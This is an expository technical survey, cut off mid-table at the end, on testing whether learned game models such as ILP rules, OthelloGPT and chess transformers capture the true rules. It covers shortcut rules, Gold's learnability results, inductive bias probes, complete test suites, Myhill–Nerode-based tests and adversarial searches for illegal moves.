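Every training trace from the key-and-door game begins with *wait, take*, so the player always has the key by the third move. Two different rules about the door therefore fit all the traces:

- *open* is legal once the player has taken the key
- *open* is legal from the third move on

The second rule is a shortcut that forbids the legal sequence *take, open* and allows the illegal sequence *wait, wait, open*. Only the illegal opening can make a model unsound, because a model that never opens the door too early makes only legal moves.

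Labelling the impossible moves in these traces would not distinguish the two rules. Both forbid opening the door on the first two moves of every trace and allow it from the third move until the door opens, so they produce the same labels.

### Either kind of learner can pick the shortcut

An ILP system with both ideas in its vocabulary could write either rule:

- `legal(open) ← has(key)`
- `legal(open) ← move_number(N), N ≥ 3`

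Both rules fit all the examples, so the choice between them depends on how the system breaks ties. A preference for fewer conditions would favour the rule based on the key, but only because the vocabulary has no single word for "third move or later".

Leaving move numbers out of the vocabulary would prevent this shortcut, but some games need them. The chess variant in Aguilar Martín's experiments has a special rule for games that reach 100 moves. A limited vocabulary still allows other shortcuts. STRIPS rules cannot count moves, but they can record that the player has waited. Every recorded opening comes after a wait, so a learner that turns every constant fact into a precondition would require both the key and a wait. Its rules would also forbid *take, open*.

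A neural network can make the same mistake. Transformers usually receive each move's position as input, but they must learn to look back for *take*. Both rules give the same legal moves at every step of the training traces, so a network can reach the same penalty with either, and training on those traces does not favor the rule about the key. Some of OthelloGPT's neurons respond mainly to the move number.

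As with the false rule about waiting twice, a person can see the move number in a rule list but not in a network's weights.

### What legal traces cannot show

One new trace beginning with *take, open* would rule out the shortcut. But if a model's only fault is that it allows illegal moves, no legal trace can rule it out. For example, a model that wrongly lets the player take the key repeatedly still fits every legal game.

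Mark Gold studied this problem in 1967. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) describes his setting as a contest between a learner and an adversary. A language is a set of strings, such as the set of all legal games. The learner has a list of candidate languages that includes the true one. The adversary shows it strings from the true language one at a time, so that every string eventually appears, and the learner names a candidate after each. The learner succeeds if its answer is correct from some point on. Gold proved that no learner can always succeed, even when the candidates are limited to the fairly simple languages that finite state machines produce.

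Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove a similar result with sets of whole numbers. Suppose the candidates include "all whole numbers", "everything from −1 up", "everything from −2 up", and so on. The adversary shows −1, 0, 1, 2 and continues upwards. The learner must eventually answer "everything from −1 up", since that may be the truth. Then the adversary shows −2 and continues upwards until the learner answers "everything from −2 up", then shows −3. If this goes on forever, the adversary shows every whole number, so the right answer was "all whole numbers", but the learner has kept returning to wrong answers. A learner that answers "all whole numbers" from the start will stay wrong if the truth is "everything from −1 up", because no example will ever contradict its answer.

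*On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) explains that negative examples remove much of this difficulty. A teacher who responds to each wrong guess with a counterexample does the same. According to *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (2015), learning from such a teacher is equivalent to learning from both positive and negative examples in Gold's setting.

Gold's result does not strictly rule out learning Othello from legal games. An Othello game has at most 60 moves, so the number of legal games is finite, and Gold showed that a learner can identify finite languages. The learner simply names the set of games it has seen, which is correct once it has seen them all, though this is hopeless in practice.

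Random play helps more, because a move's absence from the traces is then evidence that it is illegal. Suppose the traces reach the position after *wait, wait* 20 times. If *open* were legal there along with *wait* and *take*, a random player would choose it a third of the time. The chance of never seeing it would be (2/3)²⁰, or about 1 in 3,300. This argument fails for skilled play. Balogh and Jelasity note that a network trained to predict a skilled player's next move cannot distinguish illegal moves from bad ones. The argument also fails for positions that never occur in the traces, such as the one after *wait, wait* in the key-and-door traces.

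### Why valid moves are an easier goal

Kleinberg and Mullainathan changed the learner's task from naming the true language to eventually producing only new strings that belong to it. They proved that one method can do this for any list of infinite languages, even if the list itself is infinite.

The number example shows why this is easier. Suppose each candidate is a set of evenly spaced whole numbers that continues upwards without end, and the learner has seen 3 and 7. Any candidate that contains both must also contain 11, 15 and 19. The learner can safely produce these numbers without knowing which candidate is correct.

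Some lists of candidates have no such safe strings, so the general method keeps a candidate only if it fits the examples so far and lies inside every earlier candidate that also fits. The remaining candidates are therefore nested. The true language eventually joins them permanently, and from then on the method can safely produce strings from the smallest candidate it has reached, although it never identifies which candidate is the true language.

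A cautious model of the key-and-door game could use the same idea by allowing the door to open only if the player has the key *and* has reached the third move. Every move it allows is legal under both rules, so the model is sound even though its rule is not the right one. But a planner that relies on it will never find *take, open*, the quickest way to win.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's method has a similar drawback: it may produce strings from an ever narrower part of the language. Covering the whole language is much harder. *Representative Language Generation* (2025) cites a proof that the strongest form of such coverage is as hard as identifying the language.

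In a two-player game, a model cannot keep to a few familiar lines of play because the opponent chooses half the moves. Kleinberg and Mullainathan extend their result to a setting where the adversary supplies the beginning of a string and the learner must complete it. However, their theorem shows only that a suitable method exists, not that ordinary training turns a transformer into one or how many traces that would take.

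### Tracking a state without stepping through it

The key-and-door game is a small state machine with three states: no key, key, and door open. If qₜ is the state after move t and σₜ is the move, then

qₜ = δ(qₜ₋₁, σₜ)

where δ is the rule for updating the state. A program can apply δ once per move, but transformers such as OthelloGPT usually have too few layers to do the same.

Liu, Ash and colleagues (*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, 2022) studied how transformers manage without these steps. Their term "shortcut" covers any solution with far fewer layers than steps. "Shallow solution" is a clearer name here, because such a solution can be exactly right and need not be an accidental rule.

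One shallow solution combines moves in pairs. *Wait* changes nothing and *take* turns "no key" into "key", so the pair *wait, take* also turns "no key" into "key". The network can work out the effect of every pair at the same time, then combine pairs into fours and fours into eights. A hundred moves need only seven rounds, because 2⁷ = 128. Liu and colleagues prove that transformers can imitate any finite state machine in this way.

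Some machines have even shallower solutions. Suppose each press of a switch toggles a light, and the task is to say whether the light is on after a long series of moves. A transformer can count the presses in one step and check whether the total is odd, without having to represent the light's state after each press.

Liu and colleagues trained transformers with between 1 and 16 layers on 19 state machines, using sequences of 100 moves. For every machine, the best of 20 training runs was more than 99% accurate on new sequences. Training used at most a million sequences, a tiny share of those possible, so the networks could not have succeeded by memorisation.

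But accuracy fell when the test sequences differed from those used in training. In the light-switch task, each training move had a 50% chance of being a press, so nearly all sequences contained between 35 and 65 presses. A network that counts presses has to learn which totals are odd, and it may never have seen a total of 80. This explanation fits the finding that the networks were less accurate when presses were unusually rare or common. They also did worse on longer sequences. A shallow solution that is correct in principle can therefore produce a rule that works only on sequences like those in training, if training covers only some of the totals it uses.

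Recurrent networks, which update a running memory after each move, stayed accurate in these tests. Transformers that output each intermediate state and gave more weight to recent moves also stayed accurate.

*On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues, 2026) found a related weakness even when training and test sequences had the same range of lengths. The main task was to add numbers and give the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number. Transformers learned largely separate solutions for different lengths, so training on one length helped little with the others and sometimes worsened performance on them. Recurrent networks applied what they learned at one length to others. These are simple arithmetic tasks, but a transformer could similarly learn when the door opens separately for the third, fourth and fifth moves, without learning a general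 rule about the key.

### What does a network carry over to a new task?

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test called an inductive bias probe. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to extrapolate from limited data in one way rather than another. The test gives a network a small new task and examines how the network generalises, whereas the probes described earlier read a network's activations.

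In the key-and-door game, researchers could invent a label that depends only on the state, such as 0 for "no key" and 1 for "key". They would then fine-tune the network, meaning train it a little further, on two examples:

- *wait* → 0
- *wait, take* → 1

The sequence *take* distinguishes the two rules, which give the same answers on the original traces. A network that relies on the key should answer 1, while one that relies on the move number should answer 0, because *take*, like *wait*, is one move long.

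One set of labels could give a misleading result, so Vafa and colleagues repeat the procedure with 100 small datasets, assigning 0 or 1 to each state at random each time. They then calculate two scores from the predictions on other sequences:

- respecting state = P(same prediction | same state)
- distinguishing state = 1 − P(same prediction | different states)

On both rescaled measures, 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model. A network needs to score well on both, because one that always gives the same answer respects state perfectly but doesn't distinguish between different states.

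### Planets without gravity

In its best-known experiment, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems, recorded as lists of positions. The transformer's predictions were excellent, with an R² above 0.9999. If it had learned Newton's laws, it should have extrapolated from each planet's mass, relative position and relative velocity.

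It did not. After fine-tuning on simple functions of these quantities, it often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones. Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. They ran symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, on the network's predictions for five samples of solar systems. The search returned a different formula for each sample, including cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which does not depend on distance. The same search recovered Newton's law all five times from a simple model that was given the true state.

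Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it applied a different law to each sample. There is good evidence that it did not use Newton's law, but the five formulas do not show that it contained five laws. All five formulas came from one fine-tuned network, and a formula search can return a different answer each time if the network's predictions follow no simple formula.

They also gave three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the orbits of five planets and 2% of the force values, without saying that the numbers were forces. Most of the predictions were poor. This was a small test, and those models are now old.

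The published reply *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the failure to how the network received the positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate word. The network had to learn that neighbouring intervals are close together, and it learned this only roughly. Without reliable positions, it could not calculate the distances it needed to calculate gravity.

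Liu, Sanborn and colleagues used ordinary numbers for the positions and added noise during training to keep small errors from building up. They then varied how many past positions the network could see. The table shows the R² of linear probes reading two kinds of quantity from the network's activations.

| Past positions available | Gravitational force | Shape of the elliptical orbit |
|---|---|---|
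| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Given two positions, the network represented the gravitational force almost perfectly, as Newton's approach requires. Given 100, it represented the orbit's ellipse, as in Kepler's older description, and its long-range predictions were more accurate. Anyone choosing the most accurate predictor would therefore have picked the network that represented gravity less well.

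Kepler's ellipses describe these orbits correctly and fit the same traces as Newton's laws, but they predict less about new situations. The reply shows that a network's design can determine which of the two sets of rules it learns. It does not show that the two-position network would apply Newton's law to a new task, because the researchers used linear probes and a simpler simulation and did not repeat the fine-tuning test. They also chose two positions because they already knew that Newton's laws need only two.

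### Othello boards with the same legal moves

Vafa and colleagues ran the same test on five kinds of network trained on Othello. The RNN and LSTM are recurrent, and the two Mamba networks also carry a memory from move to move. The last two columns show the score for distinguishing boards separately for pairs with the same legal next moves and pairs with different ones.

| Network | Top move legal | Respecting the board | Distinguishing boards | Same legal moves | Different legal moves |
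|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 99.2% | 0.632 | 0.797 | 0.521 | 0.798 |
| LSTM | 99.6% | 0.563 | 0.610 | 0.519 | 0.610 |
| Transformer | 99.9% | 0.703 | 0.624 | 0.458 | 0.625 |
| Mamba | 99.9% | 0.682 | 0.728 | 0.485 | 0.729 |
| Mamba-2 | 99.9% | 0.653 | 0.694 | 0.553 | 0.694 |

All five networks nearly always chose legal moves, but none consistently used the board to extrapolate. They were more likely to treat two different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. A network fine-tuned to reconstruct the board often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves.

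Such a network can predict the next move well and still lack information it will need later, because two boards may allow the same moves now but different ones after the next capture. However, the networks did not group boards only by their legal moves. If they had, the scores for boards with the same legal moves would be close to 0, not around 0.5.

Other results from the same paper make the scores harder to interpret. A transformer with no Othello training scored 0.708 for respecting the board and 0.843 for distinguishing boards, at least as high as the trained one on both. But the trained transformer had clearly learned something useful about the board, because it was much better at learning new facts about it. After fine-tuning, it could tell which colour had more discs 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for a transformer that learned this task from scratch.

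Vafa and colleagues report that networks with better scores on their test also did better on such tasks, with correlations for accuracy between 0.48 and 0.96, given without a plus or minus sign. When recalculated from the published scores with the formula in the paper's main text, the correlations are negative for all three tasks, largely because of one untrained network. The results therefore do not support using the combined score to predict how well a network will learn new tasks.

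In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) offer an explanation for why the network represents some squares of the board better than others. A square that affects the next legal moves gets a direct training signal, because representing it correctly improves the next prediction. A square that doesn't affect them can still get two indirect signals. One comes from later predictions, which can use information the network stored earlier. The other exists because the network uses the same weights at every move, so learning to track a square when it affects the next legal moves also helps the network track it when it doesn't.

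Rofin and colleagues measured how strongly each signal pushed an Othello network towards its final representation of the board. For the direct signal, the 95% interval was 2.9 to 12.4 for squares that affected the next moves and −4.7 to 2.7, which includes zero, for the other squares. The combined signal was positive for both groups, but weaker for the other squares (4.4 to 10.1) than for those that affected the next moves (12.1 to 19.1). This would explain why probes can read most of the board even though the network represents some squares less well than others.

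### Similar play from different rules

In the game Wumpus World, a player explores a small cave to find gold and escape while avoiding pits and a monster, the Wumpus. A breeze indicates a pit in a neighbouring square, and a stench indicates the Wumpus. *Interpreting Deep Q-Networks* (Pawlicki, Dobies and colleagues, 2024) compared a hand-written logic program with three neural networks trained by trial and error. The researchers fitted a decision tree to each agent's choices and turned the trees into rules. They counted two rules as matching if they shared at least 60% of their conditions.

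| Agent | Games won | Games survived | Extracted rules | Rules matching the logic program's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic network | 31.5% | 71.7% | 12 | 4 |
| Network rewarded for exploring | 38.0% | 79.0% | 12 | 5 |
| Network with a memory of past squares | 45.2% | 85.2% | 13 | 7 |
| Logic program | 50.8% | 100% | 9 | – |

For example, according to the extracted rules, at the entrance without the gold and with no breeze, the logic program turns and the exploring network moves forward. Pawlicki and colleagues describe the agents' success as similar, but their win rates range from 31.5% to 50.8%.

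The extracted rules are also poor explanations. Each tree predicted its agent's choices only about 70% of the time, including the tree for the logic program, whose real rules are known. That program remembers which squares may be dangerous, but the tree used only the program's immediate observations. The extracted rules therefore leave out the memory that guides the program's decisions. They also leave out shooting the Wumpus, which the program can do.

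On larger maps, the network with memory and the logic program could get very different results even when their rules agreed more closely. On a 7×7 map, 16 of the 17 rules extracted from the network matched the logic program's, compared with 7 of 15 on a 4×4 map in the same experiment. But the network won 15% of games on the 7×7 map, while the logic program won 64%.

All these rules describe policies (what an agent does in a given situation), not world models. Two players can know the same game rules and still choose different moves, so the mismatches are not evidence that the networks learned the wrong rules of Wumpus World.

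## Can a formal specification expose a wrong model?

An environment specification can expose the move-number shortcut in the key-and-door game because it gives the legal moves after any sequence, including ones nobody has played. Testing on more traces like the training ones would never reveal the shortcut, since they all begin with *wait, take*.

### What a specification can answer

Researchers write specifications in three main forms. A state machine lists every state and has an arrow for each legal move. A logic program contains rules for deriving the legal moves and the next state from facts about the current state. Game code has a function for each kind of question. The table shows how to answer three questions about the key-and-door game in each form. The game code entries use Aguilar Martín's function names.

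| Question | State machine | Logic program | Game code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is *open* legal now? | Look for an arrow labelled *open* | Try to derive `legal(open)` | Look for *open* in `legal_actions(state)` |
| What follows *take*? | Follow the arrow to "key" | Derive the next facts, including `next(has(key))` | Run `apply_action(state, take)` |
| Is the game over? | Check whether the state is "door open" | Try to derive `terminal` | Run `is_terminal(state)` |

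State machines are the easiest to analyse, but they need an entry for every state, so for most games a logic program or code is far shorter. With any of these, a computer can find the legal moves after a sequence by replaying it from the start. A neural network gives every move a probability, so testers must also decide what counts as allowing a move. They can count only the network's top choice, or every move above a minimum probability.

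Suppose a model of the key-and-door game has the right rules for waiting and taking the key, but allows *open* from the third move on.

| Moves so far | Legal moves | Moves the model allows |
|---|---|---|
| None | wait, take | wait, take |
| take | wait, open | wait |
| wait | wait, take | wait, take |
| wait, take | wait, open | wait, open |
| wait, wait | wait, take | wait, take, open |

The model is wrong after *take* and after *wait, wait*.

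A tester could play at random, choosing each legal move with equal probability, and compare the two sets of moves at every step. Half of all random games begin with *take*, which exposes the shortcut immediately, and another quarter begin with *wait, wait*, which also exposes it. The rest begin with *wait, take*, after which the model is always right. A random game therefore has a 3/4 chance of exposing the shortcut, and the chance that five games all miss it is (1/4)⁵, about 1 in 1,000.

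A less thorough comparison that checked only whether the model allows the moves the player made would expose the shortcut only in games that begin *take, open*, a quarter of the total. Neither comparison would expose it in games that begin like the training traces.

### Checking every state

The strongest test compares the model with the specification in every situation the game can reach. Aguilar Martín did this for a tic-tac-toe program that a language model had written. A search started from the empty board and tried every legal move from each position it reached, covering 5,478 states and 16,167 transitions (moves from one state to another). The program gave the right legal moves, next states, endings and scores every time.

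This result excludes 880 differences in finished games, where the program still listed legal moves because it did not check whether the game was over. Aguilar Martín reasonably ignored these differences, since a planner never uses the list of moves once a game is over. They would matter to someone who used the program to check whether recorded games stopped when they should.

The search could check each state just once because the program's answers depend only on the state it receives, not on the moves that led to it. OthelloGPT receives a list of moves instead of a board, and it might make different predictions after two lists that lead to the same position. A full check of such a network therefore has to cover every sequence of moves. This is still possible for tic-tac-toe, which has fewer than a million move sequences.

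Exhaustive testing quickly becomes impractical as games get larger. Trike, the disc-placing game from Aguilar Martín's experiments, has more than 3 million reachable states on a board of side 6, and many sequences can lead to the same state. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) describe the general problem in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*. With V possible moves, there are roughly Vⁿ sequences of up to n moves, and a tester who sees only a model's outputs must try them all in the worst case, because the model could be wrong on any sequence left untested.

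### Proving that two sets of rules agree

A computer can sometimes compare rule models without visiting their states. *D-VAL* (Shrinah, Long and Eder, 2021) describes a tool that does this for planning rules written as preconditions and effects. First, a planning program removes any action whose effects a sequence of other actions could achieve. Then a constraint solver tries to match the facts in one rule set with the facts in the other so that the remaining actions agree. If it finds a match, the two rule sets can solve the same problems, whatever objects those problems contain. Each of the 75 test comparisons, based on 13 planning domains, took less than 43 seconds.

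The solver doesn't need the facts to have the same names. This could help with rules that contain unnamed facts, such as the p99 that Núñez-Molina and colleagues found in their learned rules for Blocksworld. But D-VAL requires both rule sets to have the same number of facts, which learned rules may not have. It also can't disprove equivalence if two or more actions in a rule set have the same effects.

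"Equivalent" has a fairly weak meaning here, because a learned model can solve the right problems and still allow a move that doesn't exist. If a model of the key-and-door game included an extra action that takes the key and opens the door in one move, D-VAL would remove that action as redundant and could still classify the model as equivalent to the true rules.

*Anthem 2.0* (Fandinno, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for comparing logic programs. The tool translates a program and its specification into logical formulas, then uses a theorem prover to look for a proof that they give the same output for every permitted input. For example, it can prove that two programs find the same prime numbers between a and b for all whole numbers a and b with a greater than 1, which no finite number of output comparisons could establish.

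The prover may need human help, even with the prime-number example, and the automatic method excludes some kinds of recursion. Someone would also have to translate a game's rules into the tool's language. Failure to find a proof is not evidence of a mistake, because the two programs may still be equivalent.

### Test suites that guarantee correctness

A tester who can't see a model's rules can still prove the model correct by assuming a limit on how many states it has. Chow (1978) and Vasilevskii independently devised the W-method for building the necessary tests. *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (2026) explains that if a model passes all the tests and has no more states than the specification, it must give the right output for each of the infinitely many possible input sequences.

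To apply the method to the key-and-door game, let the tester try any move at any time. The model answers "legal" or "illegal", and an illegal attempt ends the game. The specification then has three states: no key, key, and game over. Kruger, Junges and Rot (2024), in *Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning*, describe how to build each test from three parts:

1. Reach a state. Making no move leaves the player without the key, *take* provides the key, and an illegal *open* ends the game.
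2. Step onwards with up to k + 1 further moves, where k is the number of extra states the model might have.
3. Identify the state the model is now in. *Take* is legal only without the key, *open* is legal only with it, and neither is legal once the game is over.

If k = 0, there are three ways to reach a state, four ways to step onwards (no move or one of three) and two identifying moves. That makes 24 combinations, of which 20 are distinct.

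Suppose a model with at most three states passes all the tests. The identifying moves get different answers after each of the three reaching sequences, so those sequences lead to three different states, which must be all the model has. The tests that add a further move then show that every move from every state leads to the right state. Any longer game is a chain of such moves, so the model must handle it correctly too.

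The shortcut model has six states because it tracks both whether the player has the key and whether the player has made zero, one or at least two moves. The guarantee for k = 0 doesn't cover this model, but the tests happen to catch it because they include *take, open*. A guarantee that covers every model with up to six states requires k = 3 and 726 combinations.

This growth is the method's main weakness. *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022) gives the number of tests as at most proportional to

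n² × Iᵏ⁺¹

where n is the number of states in the specification and I is the number of possible moves. With Othello's 60 moves, each extra state multiplies this bound by 60.

Kruger and colleagues reduce the number of tests by leaving out inputs that probably don't matter. In their example, a coffee machine has four inputs (three drink buttons and a one-euro payment), and a test suite with k = 2 has 112 tests. If the tester assumes that the tea and espresso buttons never lead to a new state, 12 tests are enough, but the guarantee then depends on that assumption.

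Vaandrager and Melse (2024), in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*, question whether a tester can sensibly assume a small number of extra states, since a single yes-or-no variable in a program can double the number of states. They assume instead that every state of the model lies within k moves of a reaching sequence, and they prove that the W-method's tests give a guarantee under this assumption too. The shortcut model meets this assumption with k = 2, because the player can get to any of its states by waiting at most twice after a reaching sequence. That reduces the 726 combinations to 240.

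### Why the guarantee doesn't help with a transformer

Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Vaandrager and Melse point out that if the longest test has N moves, a model can be right for N moves and wrong on the next one.

When a program stores a small board and a few counters, a reader can work out from the code the maximum number of states it can have. A recurrent network also has a maximum in principle, because its memory is a fixed-length list of numbers. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, note that D numbers of b bits each allow at most 2ᵇᴰ states. With 512 numbers of 16 bits, that is 2⁸¹⁹², which is far too many for a test suite.

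A transformer's memory has no fixed size, because it keeps information about every earlier move and can look back at any of it. *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs* (Oren, Hassid and colleagues, 2024) describes this kind of transformer as a recurrent network with unlimited memory. Othello games have at most 60 moves, so OthelloGPT can be in only a finite number of states, but the only obvious limit on that number is the number of legal move sequences.

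Bergsträßer and colleagues studied an idealised transformer whose attention heads each attend to one earlier position. Every such transformer is equivalent to some state machine, but in some cases the smallest equivalent machine is doubly exponentially larger, meaning that its size grows like 2 to the power of an exponential in the transformer's size. Under standard assumptions, checking whether two such transformers accept the same sequences takes at least doubly exponential time in the worst case. A trained game network may be much simpler than the worst case, but a tester can't take this for granted, because it is part of what the test was meant to show.

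Agarwal and colleagues propose converting a one-layer transformer into an approximate state machine with weighted arrows, which a computer could analyse. To build it, they join every pair of sequences up to a chosen length and run the network on each result. Even with a maximum length of three, 60 possible moves give about 48 billion pairs.

### Comparing states by what can follow

A tester can't cover every sequence, so the choice of tests matters. Checking only the next move can make a very poor model look good. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen et al., 2024) gives an example using a variant of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, even if someone gets four in a row. The only illegal move is to use a full column. A model that always gives all seven columns equal probability contains no information about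 the board, but on a board with 1,000 rows, the model's next move is legal in more than 99% of states.

Vafa and colleagues base a better test on the Myhill–Nerode theorem from the 1950s. If two sequences lead to the same state, exactly the same continuations are legal after both. If they lead to different states in the smallest possible state machine, some continuation is legal after one and illegal after the other. That continuation may be long. For one pair of boards in the Connect Four variant, the shortest continuation that distinguishes them has four moves, and some continuations don't distinguish them until the 30th move.

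The researchers derive two tests from this:

- Compression: after two sequences that lead to the same state, the model should allow the same continuations.
- Distinction: after two sequences that lead to different states, the model should allow different continuations, and the differences should be the right ones.

Each distinction test starts with the shortest continuations that are legal after the first sequence but not the second. Recall is the share of these that the model also allows only after the first. Precision starts with the shortest continuations that the model allows only after the first sequence, and is the share of these that are legal only after the first. In a compression test, the model should allow the same continuations after both sequences, so a pair scores 1 if the test finds no differences and 0 if it finds any.

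The shortcut model fails both tests. *Take* and *wait, take* both leave the player with the key, but the model allows *open* only after the longer sequence. *Wait, take* and *wait, wait* lead to different states, but the model allows *open* after both, so its recall for this pair is zero.

In 2024, Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to the two Othello networks that Li, Hopkins and colleagues had trained in 2022.

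| Network | Compression | Distinction: precision | Distinction: recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Trained on championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Trained on random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

A second experiment supports the finding that the trained networks differ. Each network played whole games, but the researchers replaced some of its moves with random legal ones. When they replaced 10% of the moves, the network trained on random games completed 97% of games legally. The other network completed 5% legally, although it had made no errors when none of its moves were replaced.

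The score of zero for compression is harsh, however, because a single difference in allowed moves fails a pair of openings. The test counts a move as allowed if the network gives it at least a 1% probability, so a pair would fail if one move had a probability of 1.1% after one opening and 0.9% after the other. Training on expert games also teaches a network to give legal but bad moves a low probability, which can reduce its recall even if it has learned the right rules.

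The high scores may be inflated. The researchers sampled only 30 continuations for each compression test, so they could have missed differences. The pairs of openings also probably come from early in the game, because two random games seldom reach the same board later.

Longer continuations make the test much harder to pass. Vafa and colleagues also trained a network on random routes through Manhattan, written as lists of turns. The network scored 100% on compression when they compared only the next turn, but 50% when they compared complete continuations.

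### Searching for illegal moves

Vafa and colleagues assume that a finite state machine can describe the game. Balogh and Jelasity look for counterexamples by playing against the network. Their method needs only a function that returns the legal moves, so it also works for games that a finite state machine can't describe.

In their chess experiments, the attacker plays White and the network answers with its most likely move. For each legal move *a*, the attacker finds the illegal reply *b* to which the network would give the highest probability. It then plays the move for which that probability is greatest:

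a* = argmax over a ∈ W(s) of [ max over b ∉ W(s, a) of M(b | s, a) ]

Here, s is the sequence so far, W gives the legal next moves, and M(b | s, a) is the network's probability for b after s and a. The attacker uses the specification to keep its own moves legal and to recognise illegal replies.

This search looks only one reply ahead. Suppose the attacker chooses every move in the key-and-door game and wants the shortcut model to predict something illegal. At the start, the search can't distinguish *wait* from *take*, because the model allows nothing illegal immediately after either. If the attacker chooses *wait*, it will choose *wait* again, because the model then allows an illegal *open*. If it starts with *take*, it can never succeed, because the model's only remaining mistake is to forbid a legal move.

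The attack was nevertheless very effective against the 24 chess networks described earlier. The networks with the largest training sets chose legal moves between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time in ordinary test games. The one that learned next-move prediction from 10 million random games did so 99.86% of the time. If its errors were independent, it would make an illegal move in about 9% of games in which it moved 70 times. The attack made it play an illegal move in 97.2% of the 1,000 games that Balogh and Jelasity started from openings in its training data.

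That figure includes the 44.5% of games in which the network made an illegal move and another 50.2% in which it wrongly predicted the end of the game, though these add up to slightly less than the total. Even if only illegal moves are counted, the attack was about five times as effective as expected from the average error rate.

The network trained to predict the next move in 16 million human games from Lichess seemed much more reliable. When games started from openings in its training data, the attack succeeded in fewer than 40% of them. Balogh and Jelasity suspected that the network was good at staying close to familiar games, so they started games with random legal moves instead.

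| Random moves before the test | Games in which the attack succeeded | Games in which random play by White succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 66.7% | 24.4% |
| 40 | 78.5% | 36.0% |
| 60 | 86.4% | 49.5% |

So whether the network appeared sound depended largely on the openings. These positions would also be strange to a human player, but the same rules of chess apply to them.

Many networks also failed suddenly when games passed 150 moves (counting both players' moves), the longest length in the training data. This was most obvious in networks that had learned to spread probability over all the legal moves. One of these, trained on 10 million random games, broke the rules in 87% of games against random play, but only after an average of 131 moves beyond the 10-move opening, which is near the training limit. Vaandrager and Melse use almost exactly this failure to show that no finite set of tests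 is enough without an assumption.

A network's soundness also depends on how it chooses moves. The attack on the Lichess network from familiar openings succeeded in 65% of games when the network sampled from its four most likely options at each step instead of always taking the top one. A network could therefore be sound under one method and unsound under the other with the same weights.

### Proof, counterexample or failed search

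The table shows the strongest result each method can establish. Any of these methods can also return a counterexample, except when a theorem prover fails to find a proof.

| Method | Rule model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Checking every situation | Proof of equivalence if the game has few enough states | Proof only if there are few enough sequences |
| Reasoning about the rules | Proof for some rule languages, even with unlimited states | Intractable in the worst case |
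| Complete test suite | Proof if the number of states has a small known limit | No proof, because there is no usable limit |
| Compression and distinction | Estimate of how often the model confuses states | The same |
| Search for illegal moves | Failure to find one | The same |

A compression error occurs when a model allows a continuation after one sequence but forbids it after another that leads to the same state. The model must be wrong in one of the two cases, so every compression error contains a counterexample.

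A counterexample is more useful when the model consists of rules, because a computer can report which rule allowed the illegal move. With a network, researchers can only group the failures and look for patterns. Balogh and Jelasity found that networks trained on random games mostly went wrong when moving the king, while those trained to predict the next move in large collections of skilled games had most trouble with pawns. These patterns suggest which rules to investigate, but they don't identify the weights that need to change.

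Failing to find violations is weak evidence that a model is correct if the search was weak. Balogh and Jelasity also tried an attacker that always played the legal move the network considered least likely, an idea from the paper by Vafa and colleagues. Against the Lichess network, it succeeded in only about 6% of games that began with familiar openings, while the stronger attack broke the same network more than a third of the time. The stronger attack is also much slower. Against the next-move network trained on 10 million random games, it took about 29 seconds per game on one H100 processor, compared with less than a second for random play.

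## What can a test against the specification miss?

A test against even a perfect specification finds mistakes only in the positions it reaches. Exhaustive checks cover every position in small games, but researchers usually accept a program written by a language model once it agrees with the true game on a sample of randomly played matches. Skilled players may often reach positions that random players almost never see.

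### A rule that random games rarely trigger

To find out whether a program could pass such a test and still play badly, Aguilar Martín needed a rule that is rare in random games but important in skilled ones. Such rules were hard to find. Of six candidates for Connect Four and the small chess variant described earlier, every one that strongly affected skilled play also decided at least 12% of random games.

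The chess variant was still promising because skilled players make its games longer. When search programs played each other, 43% of games reached the 100-move limit, compared with 3% of random games. Games that reach the limit would otherwise be draws, so Aguilar Martín added the piece-count rule described earlier to decide the winner.

The rule decided 76 of 3,000 random games, or 2.5%. Aguilar Martín says it decides about half of competent games. That figure is probably too high, because the rule can decide only games that reach the limit, and only 27.5% of competent games did so in a second measurement. That is still far more than in random play.

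The main experiment matched two players that used the same tree search. One searched with the true rules and the other with a hand-written version that lacked the piece-count rule. With draws counted as half a win, the player without the rule won 40.4% of 2,400 games. When both players had the true rules, the corresponding player won 49.5% of another 2,400 games. The missing rule lowered that player's score by 9.1 percentage points.

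A program without this rule passes the acceptance test with 100% accuracy if the rule decides none of the sampled games. It is also right about at least 98% of the states its own search visits, because very few of them are at the move limit with unequal pieces. An average over states gives little weight to these positions, although they can decide the game.

Aguilar Martín then repeated the experiment with 40 programs written by GPT-5.4-mini, 20 from rules text that left out the piece-count rule and 20 from the complete text. Only programs that passed the acceptance test went on to play.

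| Rules text | Programs that passed | Games won | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the piece-count rule | 9 of 20 | 34.5% | 15.4 points |
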